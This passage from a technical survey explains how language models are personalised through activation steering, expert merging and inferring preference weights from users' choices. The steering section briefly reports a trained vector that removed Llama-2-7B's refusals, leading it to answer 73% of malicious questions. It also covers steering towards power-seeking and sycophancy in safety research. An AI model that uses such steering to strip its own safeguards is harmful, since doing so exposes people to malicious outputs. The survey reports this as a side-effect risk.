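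If h is the residual stream for one token at a chosen layer, steering replaces it with

h' = h + αv,

where v is the steering vector and α its strength. The later layers then work with h' instead of h. A negative α pushes the output towards the opposite quality.

The usual way to find v is to subtract one average activation from another. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers. For each of three questions, we take a concise answer and a detailed one, and record the residual stream's average over the tokens of each answer.

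| Question | Concise answer | Detailed answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 3 | (2, 3) | (0, 3) | (2, 0) |

The average difference is v = (2, 0). The second number changes from question to question, but its differences average to zero. If a new prompt gives h = (1, 4), steering with α = 0.5 changes it to (2, 4), and α = 1 changes it to (3, 4). At α = 1, the first number equals its average for concise answers.

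The vector can pick up anything that consistently differs between the two sides. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) therefore uses 200 pairs of sentences per personality trait, matched for length, topic and sentence structure. *Persona Matters* (2026) instead asks the model 20 questions under two system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one encouraging its opposite, and keeps only responses that an AI judge finds coherent and true to the prompt. Matching for length is impossible when the trait is brevity, so a brevity vector may also discourage lists or examples.

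### Choosing the layer and the strength

No formula gives the best layer to steer. *Persona Matters* uses one about halfway through the model, because middle layers worked best in earlier research. Developers can also test several layers on held-out prompts, but the layer they choose may not be the best one for another vector for the same trait. *SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) selected layers for seven traits in two models, using two methods of finding the vectors. The two methods led to the same layer in only six of 14 cases, and for one trait they led to layers 5 and 31.

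The developer also has to find the strength, α, by trial. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tests strengths from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5 for each of 53 traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) chooses a strength at which the text stays coherent. A small push changes the next-token scores roughly in proportion to α, but the error in this approximation grows with the square of the push, much as the error of a merge grows with the squared distance between the experts. An α of 0.7 therefore has no fixed relation to a preference weight of 0.7.

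### Optimising the vector on preference pairs

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* that a mean-difference vector may describe the text a model reads rather than the text it writes. A common version of the method adds the letter of an answer to a multiple-choice question, then records the activations at that letter. In one example, the question is whether to claim buried gold in secret, and the added letter selects "yes". Even with the wealth-seeking vector applied, the model went on to recommend honesty, so the activation at that letter was a poor guide to what the model would write.

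Their method, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), trains the vector on pairs of complete responses and leaves the model frozen. If y⁺ shows the desired behaviour and y⁻ the opposite, the loss for one pair is

−log σ( dβ·[log(π_{dv}(y⁺|x)/π(y⁺|x)) − log(π_{dv}(y⁻|x)/π(y⁻|x))] ),

where π is the original model and π_{dv} is the same model with dv added to its activations. This is the DPO loss with the steered model as the policy and the unsteered one as the reference model. For each batch, d is set at random to 1 or −1. When d = −1, training subtracts the vector and favours y⁻, so the finished vector works in both directions.

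Cao and colleagues tested BiPO mainly on Llama-2-7B. Without steering, the model's answer to whether it would like to be US president was a polite no. At a steering strength of 2, the answer became "Yes, I would definitely want to", and at −2 it described the idea as a bad one. By GPT-4's ratings, BiPO vectors gave a wider range of control than mean-difference vectors. They also worked on two fine-tuned versions of the model, so a developer may not need a new vector after every fine-tuning run.

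### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to monitor and control a model's character traits, including sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) and hallucination (making up facts). The method averages the model's activations over whole responses that show a trait, then subtracts the average over responses that don't.

We can also use the same vector to monitor a trait, by measuring how far an activation lies along it. In the two-number example, concise answers average 3 on the first number and detailed ones average 1, so a value of 2.8 suggests that the model is writing a concise answer. This works only if the values for the two kinds of answer are well separated. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found clear separation for behaviours that were easy to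 steer and considerable overlap for others.

There is also evidence that persona vectors can change a trait. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that steering during generation reduced the expression of unwanted traits from between 4% and 34% to below 6% on every model tested. This shows that steering can suppress a fairly weak tendency, but not that it can reverse a strong one.

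### FleetPilot and the user's past responses

A persona vector stands for one named trait, but much of a person's style has no name. FleetPilot, which Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fleet Pilot*, introduced, builds vectors from the user's history instead:

1. Take a past query and the response the user wrote or chose.
2. Run the model on them twice, once with related items from the same user's history as context and once with items from other users. The query and response stay the same.
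3. Average the activations over the response tokens in each run and subtract. The difference comes from the context, since the response text is identical.
4. For a new query, find the most similar past queries and average their vectors.

Each transformer layer has an attention step and then a small network (an MLP) that processes each token separately. FleetPilot computes two vectors. It adds the first to the residual stream after attention and before the MLP runs, so the MLP responds to the change. It adds the second to the MLP's output.

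Du and colleagues tested this on 200 users per dataset. The tasks included writing news headlines and paper abstracts in the user's style and choosing the right web function for a request. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the output shares with the user's real text. All methods except the no-history one also had past examples in the prompt.

| Method | Headlines, ROUGE-1 | Abstracts, ROUGE-1 | Web functions, accuracy |
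|---|---|---|---|
| No user history | 0.143 | 0.350 | 60.2% |
| Five past examples in the prompt | 0.167 | 0.377 | 83.3% |
| A LoRA adapter for each user | 0.178 | 0.385 | 83.9% |
| Persona vectors from responses | 0.171 | 0.395 | 81.2% |
| FleetPilot, after attention only | 0.175 | 0.394 | 85.9% |
| FleetPilot, both places | 0.182 | 0.399 | 85.7% |

Most of the improvement over using no history comes from putting examples in the prompt. Steering adds a little more, and the second injection helps with writing but not with web functions. When each user had only about six past abstracts, FleetPilot scored 0.392 and the separate adapters 0.376, which supports steering for users with little history. But ordinary persona vectors scored 0.391, so this result is only weak evidence that FleetPilot's more elaborate design helps.

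The user's own context is also chosen for its relevance to the query, while the other users' context in the contrast is a random sample. The vector may therefore partly encode the use of relevant context rather than the user's writing style. Du and colleagues acknowledge that topic, length and factual content could affect the vectors. The paper does not report using relevant context from other users, which would be a better contrast, or applying one user's vectors to another, which would show whether the vectors are personal at all.

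FleetPilot increased generation time by 6% to 16% and stored less than 1 MB per user, compared with about 18 MB for an adapter.

### VISTA and survey answers

Some users have no history but will answer a few questions. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses survey answers much as GPO does for groups, but turns them into a change in the model's activations.

VISTA uses an encoder to summarise a person's answers as 32 numbers, which the encoder learns to do by predicting people's other answers. A hypernetwork, a network that produces settings for another network, converts these numbers into a vector of length 1, which VISTA adds at layer 10 of a frozen Llama-3-8B model. Training adjusts only the hypernetwork, by comparing the steered model's choice with the person's real answer, so nobody has to name a trait or write contrasting examples.

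The main tests used the World Values Survey, with 848 unseen respondents from the US and UK, and PrimeX, a US survey in which 18 answers about general beliefs were used to predict specific opinions. Xu and colleagues trained the encoder on the World Values Survey and reused it on PrimeX. To separate personalisation from the general effect of steering, they also gave the model the average respondent's numbers or another person's. The last row of the table is derived from the share of answers that matched the majority view.

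| Method | World Values Survey, accuracy (%) | PrimeX, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA, own answers | 64.87 | 63.26 |
| VISTA, average respondent | 63.31 | 60.85 |
| VISTA, another person's answers | 62.58 | 58.00 |
| Own answers in the prompt | 62.25 | 62.85 |
| Another person's answers in the prompt | 60.44 | 60.21 |
| Always the most common answer | about 73 | about 62 |

The controls show that the vectors carry information about individuals. On the World Values Survey, however, the steered model was less accurate than always giving the most common answer. The encoder's own predictions, made without the language model, were right 78.9% of the time, so the encoder doesn't explain the low accuracy. Knowing the person improved those predictions by 6.2 percentage points over the average respondent, but improved the steered model's by only 1.6, so most of the benefit was lost between the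 encoder and the language model's choice. On PrimeX the two gains were similar, at 1.8 and 2.4 points.

VISTA's advantage over the prompt was also clear only on the full World Values Survey. The two were statistically tied on PrimeX and on the survey questions that divided people most. The hypernetwork had also learned from thousands of other respondents, and a newer model might make better use of 130 answers in its prompt.

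VISTA kept 94% of the gain it got from the full survey when people answered an average of about eight questions, chosen from the 131. For free text, it places 16 learned vectors before the prompt instead of shifting activations, so its writing results are not evidence about steering.

### SYNC and several vectors at once

FleetPilot and VISTA give each user one combined change. A developer with separate vectors for several preferences could add them, but the vectors can interfere with each other. Suppose the vector for concise answers is (2, 0) and the one for friendly answers is (−1, 2). Their sum is (1, 2), which has only half the intended push towards concision.

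Cao and colleagues found no such loss when they added BiPO vectors for power-seeking and wealth-seeking. GPT-4 scored power-seeking on a scale from 1 to 4, and the score rose from 2.38 with the power-seeking vector alone to 2.67 with both. But these traits are closely related, so their vectors may well reinforce each other, which vectors for brevity and detail cannot do.

SYNC, Wicaksana and colleagues' method, keeps the vectors separate by adding them at different layers, which it chooses again at every generated token. It scores each layer for each vector by how closely the layer's recent activations align with that vector, compared with their usual alignment and their alignment with the other vectors. Each trait then gets the layer that scores highest for it, with no two traits sharing a layer. While the model reads the prompt, SYNC instead adds the average of all the vectors at every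 layer.

Wicaksana and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B towards three or four traits at once. An AI judge scored each trait from 1 to 5 at steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. The table gives the average change in score per unit of strength for four of the seven traits, on Llama with mean-difference vectors.

| Trait | One averaged vector | A fixed layer for each trait | SYNC |
|---|---|---|---|
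| Power-seeking | 0.026 | 0.216 | 0.365 |
| Wealth-seeking | −0.001 | 0.039 | 0.188 |
| Hallucinating | 0.070 | 0.059 | 0.322 |
| Sycophantic | 0.034 | 0.222 | 0.158 |

Across all traits, models and types of vector, SYNC had the strongest effect in 21 of 28 cases, and its lead over both alternatives was statistically significant in 15. It was never best for sycophancy. The averaged vector did badly. Wicaksana and colleagues attribute this to interference, but averaging four vectors also reduces each one to a quarter of its strength.

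Choosing layers at every token seems to matter less than the paper's main argument implies. When Wicaksana and colleagues kept SYNC's treatment of the prompt but fixed the layers during generation, most of the improvement remained. Choosing layers dynamically added a significant gain in the target traits in only one of four combinations of model and vector type. Much of SYNC's advantage may therefore come from steering the whole prompt at every layer, a much larger intervention than the alternatives make. The traits tested were harmful ones chosen for safety research, and nobody has shown that the method can balance ordinary preferences such as brevity and friendliness.

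### Inputs that move the wrong way

A steering vector that works on average can have the opposite effect on a particular prompt. Braun and colleagues tested mean-difference vectors on 36 multiple-choice datasets with Llama-2-7B. Steering made the desired answer less likely in about a third of cases, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had already found that the effect of steering varied widely between inputs, and that some vectors stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt.

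This is partly because a behaviour may not have a single direction. Suppose the activation differences between funny and serious answers to three questions are (3, 0), (3, 1) and (−3, 2). Their average, (1, 1), points slightly away from the funny answer for the third question, since 1 × (−3) + 1 × 2 = −1. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, which a developer can check before using a vector.

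The number of examples also matters. Different samples of 5 to 30 pairs gave very different vectors, while samples of 200 to 500 pairs gave almost identical ones. Few individual users provide 200 examples, so a vector based on one person's data may be mostly noise. VISTA avoids this by learning from many people's data how to map answers to vectors. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that vectors carry over best to new prompts when the model already shows the behaviour without steering. This resembles the finding that adapters merge best when the original model was already close to the right answer.

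Of the three 2026 systems, only VISTA reports separate results for cases where steering might do harm. On PrimeX, it raised accuracy by 11.2 points for answers that differed from the majority view but lowered it by 3.7 points for answers that agreed. FleetPilot and SYNC report averages over prompts, which could hide many outputs that got worse.

### Lost fluency and side effects

Strong steering can produce activations unlike any the later layers handled in training. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, coherence usually stayed above 89%, but fell to 40% when the hallucination vector was applied to a Llama model at a strength of 3. None of the three systems measures how fluency changes with strength. FleetPilot's word-overlap scores would probably reveal a complete collapse in fluency, but not awkward prose. VISTA's steered model only picks an answer letter, and SYNC's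 judge scores the traits rather than the quality of the writing.

A vector can also change behaviour it wasn't meant to affect. Cao and colleagues measured general knowledge with the MMLU benchmark. Accuracy was 45.9% without steering and between 45.4% and 46.0% at strengths of 1 and −1. They did not report MMLU accuracy at 2 and −2. Safety may be more sensitive than knowledge. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* suggests that persona vectors partly overlap with the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Preventative steering improved safety in most of the paper's runs, but not with the sycophancy vector on Llama.

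FleetPilot's evaluation does not test for side effects, and Xu and colleagues say they did not check whether VISTA weakens safety behaviour. SYNC's evaluation measures whether a prompt about one requested trait also brings out the others, but not whether unrelated behaviour changes. Steering can weaken safety behaviour, since Cao and colleagues also trained a vector to remove refusals, and with it Llama-2-7B answered 73% of malicious questions, compared with none before. A service that lets users adjust steering strengths should therefore offer only vectors and ranges that have been tested.

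### Access to the activations

Steering requires access to the model's activations while it runs. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add a different vector for each user, but a customer using an ordinary text API can do this only if the provider offers steering. The vectors also depend on the model, so Xu and colleagues would have to retrain their hypernetwork for another base model, although their encoder could stay the same.

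A written instruction has neither limitation, and Xu and colleagues cite research in which prompting changed personality traits more effectively than adding vectors did. Steering is therefore most useful to an operator who controls the model and wants to express something that is hard to put into words or would take up too much of every prompt.

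## Finding a user's coefficients from their choices

Merging and logit mixing need a coefficient for each expert. Few users could say whether they want a brevity coefficient of 0.3 or 0.4, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM), introduced in *The Missing Coefficients* in September 2026, estimates the coefficients from such choices.

### Bayesian Pairwise Merging

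All users share the same library of L experts, each trained on a different reward. For a new user, the procedure has five steps:

1. Show the user pairs of responses and record which one they choose. Score both responses on every reward, and standardise each reward by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Subtract the second response's scores from the first's, then divide all the differences by the largest one, ignoring its sign. The result is a list d of L numbers between −1 and 1.
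3. Assume that the user picks the first response with probability σ(w·d/τ), where w holds the unknown preference weights and w·d is the weighted sum of the differences.
4. Start from a prior, a probability distribution over w and τ before any choices, and update it with Bayes' rule. The updated distribution is called the posterior.
5. Merge the experts, using the posterior mean of w as the coefficients.

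The temperature τ measures how inconsistent the user's choices are. When τ is small, the user usually picks the better option even if its advantage is slight, and when τ is large, the user chooses almost at random. Without τ, the model could never predict a choice with more than 73% confidence, because w·d is at most 1.

The prior is symmetric across rewards, so a user who has made no choices gets the uniform merge. The update requires no training and runs on ordinary processors. The last step uses the preference weights as merge coefficients, and the merged model can miss the requested trade-off even when those weights are right.

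Step 2 keeps the direction of the difference between two responses but discards its size. Two answers that differ by a few words can therefore give the same d as a one-line answer and a full page. Users would probably choose less consistently between the two similar answers, but the model predicts the same consistency for both pairs.

### Three choices of the short answer

In the three-answer example, the short answer scores 2 higher than the detailed one on brevity and 2 lower on detail, so d = (1, −1). Let τ be 0.5, and suppose the user's brevity weight is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, with equal prior probability. The user then picks the short answer with probability σ(−1.6), σ(0) or σ(1.6), respectively. The table shows what happens if they pick it three times.

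| Brevity weight | Prior | Probability of one such choice | Probability of three | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.177 |
| 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.832 | 0.576 | 0.816 |

The mean brevity weight rises from 0.5 to 0.68 after the first choice, 0.77 after the second and 0.82 after the third. The developer would therefore merge the two experts with weights of 0.82 for brevity and 0.18 for detail.

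### How informative a comparison is

Now suppose the first response is better than the second by the same amount on both rewards, so d = (1, 1). The weights sum to one, so w·d is 1 for every user, and every user picks the first response with probability σ(2) ≈ 88%. The mean brevity weight stays at 0.5 however often the user picks the first response. Such choices are evidence of how consistent the user is, but not direct evidence of the trade-off.

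Most pairs fall between these two cases. With two rewards, the information that one choice gives about the brevity weight (its Fisher information) is

p(1 − p) · ((d₁ − d₂)/τ)²,

where p is the probability that the user picks the first response. At equal weights and τ = 0.5, this is 4 for d = (1, −1) and about 0.15 for d = (1, 0.5). It would take about 27 comparisons of the second kind to learn as much as from one of the first. A developer who can choose the pairs should therefore look for responses that are good in different ways, and avoid pairs in which one response is simply better.

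With more rewards, the pairs also have to differ from each other. Weights for 29 rewards can vary in 28 independent directions, because they must sum to one. *The Missing Coefficients* proves that n comparisons give direct evidence about at most n of these directions, so ten choices leave at least 18 to the prior. Even a hundred choices may not cover them all, because if two rewards almost always rise and fall together, hardly any pair can show which one the user cares about. Better pairs can solve this problem, unlike cases where no data of the same kind could tell two populations apart.

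### Results with simulated personas

The paper tested BPM on summaries of radiology reports (29 experts), image captions (21) and short stories (16), using models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Many of the rewards were standard automatic scores, such as word overlap with a reference text. Larger language models played six or seven personas per task. One was an emergency clinician who wants the most urgent conclusion first, stated as briefly as possible, and another was a ward clinician who would rather read a longer summary than miss something.

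Each persona judged every pair in both orders, and only choices that were consistent and not ties counted towards the total of 100. The same model, with the same persona description, then judged the finished systems on new inputs. The table gives the percentage of decided comparisons that BPM won.

| BPM compared with | Radiology summaries | Image captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform merge | 91.7 | 77.1 | 64.3 |
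| Starting model, not personalised | 76.8 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Merge with weights guessed from the persona's description | 59.6 | 72.0 | 58.9 |
| Starting model prompted with principles inferred from the choices | 63.9 | 50.2 | 52.0 |
| Merge with maximum-likelihood weights | 28.4 | 44.7 | 43.4 |
| Model trained on the persona's choices with DPO | 37.9 | 7.9 | 36.1 |

BPM starts out as the uniform merge, so the first row shows that 100 choices contain useful information about the persona. The 91.7% is partly due to a weak opponent, since the starting model was harder to beat on that task. The win rates leave out ties and cases where the verdict changed with the order of the answers. Counting each of these as half a win lowers the three results against the uniform merge to 76.5%, 71.9% and 58.6%.

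For the third row, a language model read the persona's description and divided 100 points among the rewards, much like the module He and colleagues suggested. BPM did better on all three tasks without seeing the description. Perhaps it is hard to tell from a description which of 29 technical scores will matter to someone.

In the fourth row, a language model read the same 100 choices and wrote down the principles behind them, and these were added to the starting model's prompt. This did about as well as BPM on captions and stories and needs no experts, which challenges the whole approach. A developer who doesn't already have a library of experts should try this prompting method first.

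BPM lost clearly to models trained with DPO on the same choices, especially on captions. DPO can learn from anything that distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones, while merging can only rebalance what the experts already do. Most of the caption rewards measured accuracy or similarity to reference captions, but one persona was a magazine editor who wanted vivid prose. With 500 choices, BPM's win rates against DPO rose to 57.6%, 16.0% and 49.0%, although each DPO model still trained for 40 steps. The radiology win rate depends heavily on the judge. On one set of 500 choices, it was 55.4% with the original judge and 83.3% with GPT-5 mini.

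The argument for merging is therefore that it takes less computation per user, which helps only when there are many users. Each DPO model processed 1,280 pairs during training, while the radiology library took 29 training runs that each generated 12,800 summaries.

The inferred weights can also be used to train a policy. For each of two radiology personas, the researchers trained one on the 29 rewards, weighted by BPM's estimates from 500 choices. These policies won 59.1% and 48.8% of decided comparisons with the corresponding merges, and neither result differed clearly from an even split. On this task, merging seems to lose little compared with training on the same weights.

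### What the prior contributes

Maximum likelihood uses the same model of choices but has no prior. It picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable, so in the example, three choices of the short answer would give brevity a weight of 1 if any weight were allowed. The personas preferred its merges to BPM's on every task. They still did with 500 choices, when BPM won between 43.9% and 46.3% of the time, probably because BPM's prior pulls the weights towards the uniform merge, which most personas disliked.

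BPM's coefficients depend less on which choices the user made than maximum likelihood's do. The researchers fitted each method to three samples of 100 choices and summed the absolute differences between the resulting weights, which can total at most 2. The average total was 0.31 for BPM and 0.98 for maximum likelihood on captions, and 0.47 and 0.81 on radiology summaries. But stability is of little use by itself, since the uniform merge is perfectly stable and ignores the user.

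The posterior also measures how uncertain the weights are, which could help a developer decide when to ask for more choices. In simulations that matched BPM's assumptions, its 90% intervals for w/τ contained the true value 88.9% of the time after 10 choices and 89.2% after 25. However, intervals based on the prior alone contained it 89.8% and 89.9% of the time and were slightly narrower. The good coverage therefore comes mostly from giving the method the correct prior. When the simulated users' weights came from a more spread-out prior than BPM assumed, its intervals for w contained the true value only 71% to 77% of the time.

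Even a few choices can be useful. BPM beat the uniform merge after 10 choices on all three tasks, so the estimated weights can improve before the intervals narrow at all.

The only human test had one participant, an author of the paper. The participant compared captions in two roles, making 100 usable choices as someone choosing text for a children's picture book and then 89 as a magazine editor. In each role, the participant then compared the two resulting models with the uniform merge and with each other, using 100 images for each comparison.

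| Role | Model fitted to that role, compared with | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture book | Uniform merge | 44 | 8 | 48 |
| Magazine editor | Uniform merge | 84 | 7 | 9 |
| Picture book | Magazine-editor model | 89 | 5 | 6 |
| Magazine editor | Picture-book model | 93 | 3 | 4 |

The method can evidently learn from a person's choices, not only a language model's. But the participant was acting out two sharply opposed roles and knew what the researchers hoped to find. It remains unknown whether ordinary users, whose preferences are milder and less consistent, would notice a difference.

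### Spectral Souping

BPM's weights cannot be negative, so it can learn that a user doesn't care about a quality but not that they dislike it. *The Missing Coefficients* also tried an estimator that allows negative coefficients, adapted from Chow and colleagues' Spectral Souping. With 100 choices, BPM won 24.3%, 15.6% and 33.2% of decided comparisons against it. The two methods also added up the adapters differently, but the results barely changed when both used full updates. Negative coefficients probably explain much of the gap, particularly on captions, where removing the prior alone helped much less.

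Spectral Souping itself does without separate reward models when it learns the coefficients, because the experts do the scoring. It relies on the same log-ratios from which logit mixing recovers rewards. If the user prefers y⁺ to y⁻, expert k contributes

Δ_k = log(π_k(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π_k(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)),

and the loss for that choice is −log σ(λ₁Δ₁ + … + λ_KΔ_K). This is ordinary logistic regression with one unknown per expert, so a computer can solve it quickly.

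Chow and colleagues also give a rule for updating the coefficients after every choice. It keeps a current estimate λ and a matrix S that describes the uncertainty about it. If p is the probability that the current estimate gave to the user's actual choice, the update is

S_new⁻¹ = S⁻¹ + p(1 − p)·ΔΔᵀ and λ_new = λ + (1 − p)·S_new·Δ.

A choice that the model already expected has p close to 1 and hardly changes the coefficients, while a surprising one changes them more.

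In the three-answer example, a user who prefers the short answer to the detailed one gives Δ = (2, −2), which is exactly the difference in the two rewards. If the coefficients start at 0.5 each with a variance of 1, the first such choice has p = 0.5 and moves them to 0.83 and 0.17. The second choice moves them to 0.93 and 0.07, and the third to 0.99 and 0.01. A fourth makes the coefficient for detail slightly negative, so the policy begins to avoid detail.

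The coefficients then determine the policy in one of several ways. The most direct is to mix logits:

(1 − λ₁ − … − λ_K)·logit_ref + λ₁·logit₁ + … + λ_K·logit_K.

Alternatively, the developer can sample a token from the reference model and use the experts' probabilities to accept or reject it. This becomes slow when the user's policy is far from the reference model, because most tokens are rejected. The developer can also apply the coefficients to the experts' LoRA adapters, using separate coefficients for each layer if necessary.

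### What the bound assumes

Chow and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse the mixture can be than a policy trained for the user. The proof's two main assumptions are that every reward is a linear function of the reference model's internal features and that what comes next depends only on a limited number of recent tokens. Chow and colleagues justify the second assumption by the model's fixed context window.

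The proof uses the Q-value of a token, which is the highest total future reward, minus the KL penalty, that a policy can achieve after choosing that token. Under these assumptions, every user's Q-values are linear functions of the same features, so the Q-values of each user and each expert can be written as a list of numbers, one per feature. If the user's list is a weighted sum of the experts' lists, mixing the experts with the right coefficients gives exactly the user's best policy.

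The bound on the lost value adds three terms:

- the distance between the user's list and the mixture's
- the mismatch between the user's weights w_k and the coefficients' relative sizes, |λ_k|/(|λ₁| + … + |λ_K|)
- a penalty for negative coefficients.

When the mixture is perfect, only the first term has to be zero. The right coefficients may differ from the user's weights, or include a negative coefficient, and the bound is then above zero even though no performance is lost. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that this keeps the bound from being tight. The bound therefore doesn't support the claim in their introduction that performance comes arbitrarily close to that of a policy trained for the user.

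The guarantee also applies to the best possible coefficients, not to those learned from a few choices. The analysis covers adapters on the model's final layer, whereas the experiments put adapters in all the intermediate layers.

### Results for Spectral Souping

The experiments used Gemma 3 models and three tasks, each with several simulated users whose preferences had not been used to train the experts. Chow and colleagues compared the results with RLHF run separately for each user, which they treat as a practical upper limit.

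| Task | Experts | Share of per-user RLHF's performance | Experts below which performance fell sharply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering general prompts (UltraFeedback) | 30 | 83% | 7 |
| Expanding prompts for an image generator | 32 | 88% | 5 |
| Coaching people about sleep | 15 | 72% | 13 |

Spectral Souping did better than Personalized Soups, even after Chow and colleagues tuned the merge weights, and better than the guided decoding method PAD. The percentages are hard to compare across tasks because they depend on where each score's zero is set, as in the comparison between logit mixing and merging.

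The last column is more useful to a developer. On the first two tasks, a few experts covered most of what the users wanted. The sleep coach needed nearly all of its 15 experts, which represented high, medium and low levels of five personality traits. The simulated users judged coaching on qualities such as tone and the quality of the plan, so the personality experts may have been a poor match for those criteria. Removing experts affected larger models less.

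### LoRe and PReF

Both methods so far require the developer to decide in advance which qualities matter. LoRe, by Bose and colleagues, and PReF, by Shenfeld and colleagues, both from 2025, learn them instead from the choices of many users. As *The Missing Coefficients* describes them, they infer a new user's weights over reward components that all users share. In symbols, the reward for user u is

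r_u(x,y) = w_{u,1}·φ₁(x,y) + … + w_{u,K}·φ_K(x,y),

where the components φ_k are the same for everybody and only the weights belong to the user.

This works if people's tastes vary in only a few ways. A table of how 1,000 users would score 10,000 responses has 10 million entries. With five components, 55,000 numbers are enough to fill in the table, five for each user and five for each response. Once the components are known, a new user has to make enough choices to estimate five weights, compared with up to 29 in BPM. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that with little feedback, several sets of weights may explain the choices equally well.

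The learned components can capture a difference in taste that no developer thought to name, if enough of the earlier users differed in that way. But they may be hard to interpret, because the same rewards can be split into components in many ways. For example, replacing φ₁ and φ₂ with their sum and difference leaves every user's predicted rewards unchanged once the weights are adjusted. A learned component also has no existing expert, so the developer would have to train one or use the reward to guide decoding.

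*The Missing Coefficients* compared BPM with a merge whose weights came from a penalised regression, meant to represent how LoRe and PReF estimate a user's weights. With 100 choices, BPM won 74.9%, 72.1% and 57.3% of decided comparisons. However, the regression used the same fixed rewards as BPM and left out the learned components that are the main idea of LoRe and PReF, so the result is weak evidence of how well those two methods work.

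### Merge-then-Adapt and past behaviour

A user who has already written reviews or headlines may not need to make any choices. Merge-then-Adapt, introduced in *MTA* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), finds coefficients by comparing the user's history with other people's.

The developer first embeds the histories of many existing users and groups users whose embeddings are similar. The most active user in each group becomes an anchor, and the developer trains a LoRA adapter on that user's data. For a new user, the developer finds the two anchors with the most similar histories and merges their adapters in proportion to the similarities. If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, the coefficients are 0.57 and 0.43. The developer then freezes the merged model and trains a very small adapter (of rank 4, for example) on the new user's history.

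Li and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B on five tasks from LaMP, a benchmark built from real people's past texts and ratings. Each task had 100 test users with little history. The table compares the complete method with three alternatives: putting one, three or five past examples in the prompt (best result shown), training a separate adapter for each user (OPPU), and PROPER, which trains on the whole population, then on groups, then on individuals.

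| Task | Past examples in the prompt | OPPU | PROPER | Merge-then-Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.193 | 0.214 | 0.215 | 0.240 |
| Titles of academic papers, ROUGE-1 | 0.493 | 0.484 | 0.512 | 0.529 |
| Product ratings, average error (lower is better) | 0.396 | 0.243 | 0.207 | 0.198 |
| Film tags, accuracy | 40.3% | 41.7% | 43.1% | 44.4% |

Merge-then-Adapt scored best on all four measures. On film tags, though, PROPER had a higher F1 score (0.316 against 0.259), which combines precision and recall. For paper titles, training a separate adapter did worse than putting examples in the prompt, which fits Li and colleagues' argument that a short history is not enough to train an adapter from scratch.

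Users with similar histories can have different preferences. If two people both write about football, their text embeddings will be similar even if one wants sober headlines and the other wants jokes. Cosine similarities between texts on the same subject also tend to be close together, so the coefficients will often be near one half whatever the user's taste. The very small adapter trained at the end can correct some of this, but it has to be trained and stored separately for each user.

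## What preference data cannot determine

A personalised model can disappoint its users for several reasons. The method may fail to make the model follow a preference that the developer already knows, which is the problem that merging, conditioning and steering address. The developer may have too few of a user's choices to estimate their preferences, as can happen when Bayesian Pairwise Merging infers weights over known rewards. Or quite different preferences may produce the same data, so more of that data does not help. Statisticians call preferences identifiable when unlimited data of a given kind would determine them.

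### Three populations with the same split

Suppose a developer shows 1,000 people a short answer and a detailed one, and 500 people choose each. This could mean that half always want short answers and half always want detail, that nobody cares and everyone picks at random, or that people have a preference whenever someone asks but it changes with their mood.

| Population | Choose the short answer | Choose the same answer when asked again | Choose "no preference" if they can |
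|---|---|---|---|
| Half always want short, half always want detail | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Everyone's preference changes at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking a million people once would only measure the 50% more precisely. Asking each person twice distinguishes the first population from the other two, and adding a "no preference" option distinguishes those two from each other.

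A brevity expert and a detail expert would serve the first population perfectly. In the other two, they would fit noise, because a person's first choice would not predict their next one. If the developer sorted people by their first choice and trained an expert on each half, both experts would still look specialised, because each would have learned from one-sided data. People whose preference changes with their mood might still like a setting they can adjust, but a permanently assigned expert would be wrong half the time.

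### Hidden context and Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, the day of the week, the instructions the annotator followed and random errors of judgement.

Pooled training uses Borda count to combine choices made in different contexts. For the 60 brevity readers and 40 detail readers in the three-answer example, the counts are 0.6 for the short answer, 0.5 for the balanced one and 0.4 for the detailed one.

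Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences. If the 40 detail readers claim to prefer the balanced answer to the detailed one, the balanced answer wins every comparison between the two, and its count rises to 0.7. That puts it first, so the detail readers get an answer they value at 1.5 instead of one they value at 0. The pooled data would look the same if they sincerely preferred the balanced answer.

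Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utility from comparisons, even with unlimited data. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B by one point, and 40% prefer B by one point. A is then better on average by 0.2 points. If the 40% prefer B by ten points instead, B is better on average by 3.4 points. If everyone always chooses the answer they prefer, their choices are the same in both cases, even if they are asked twice.

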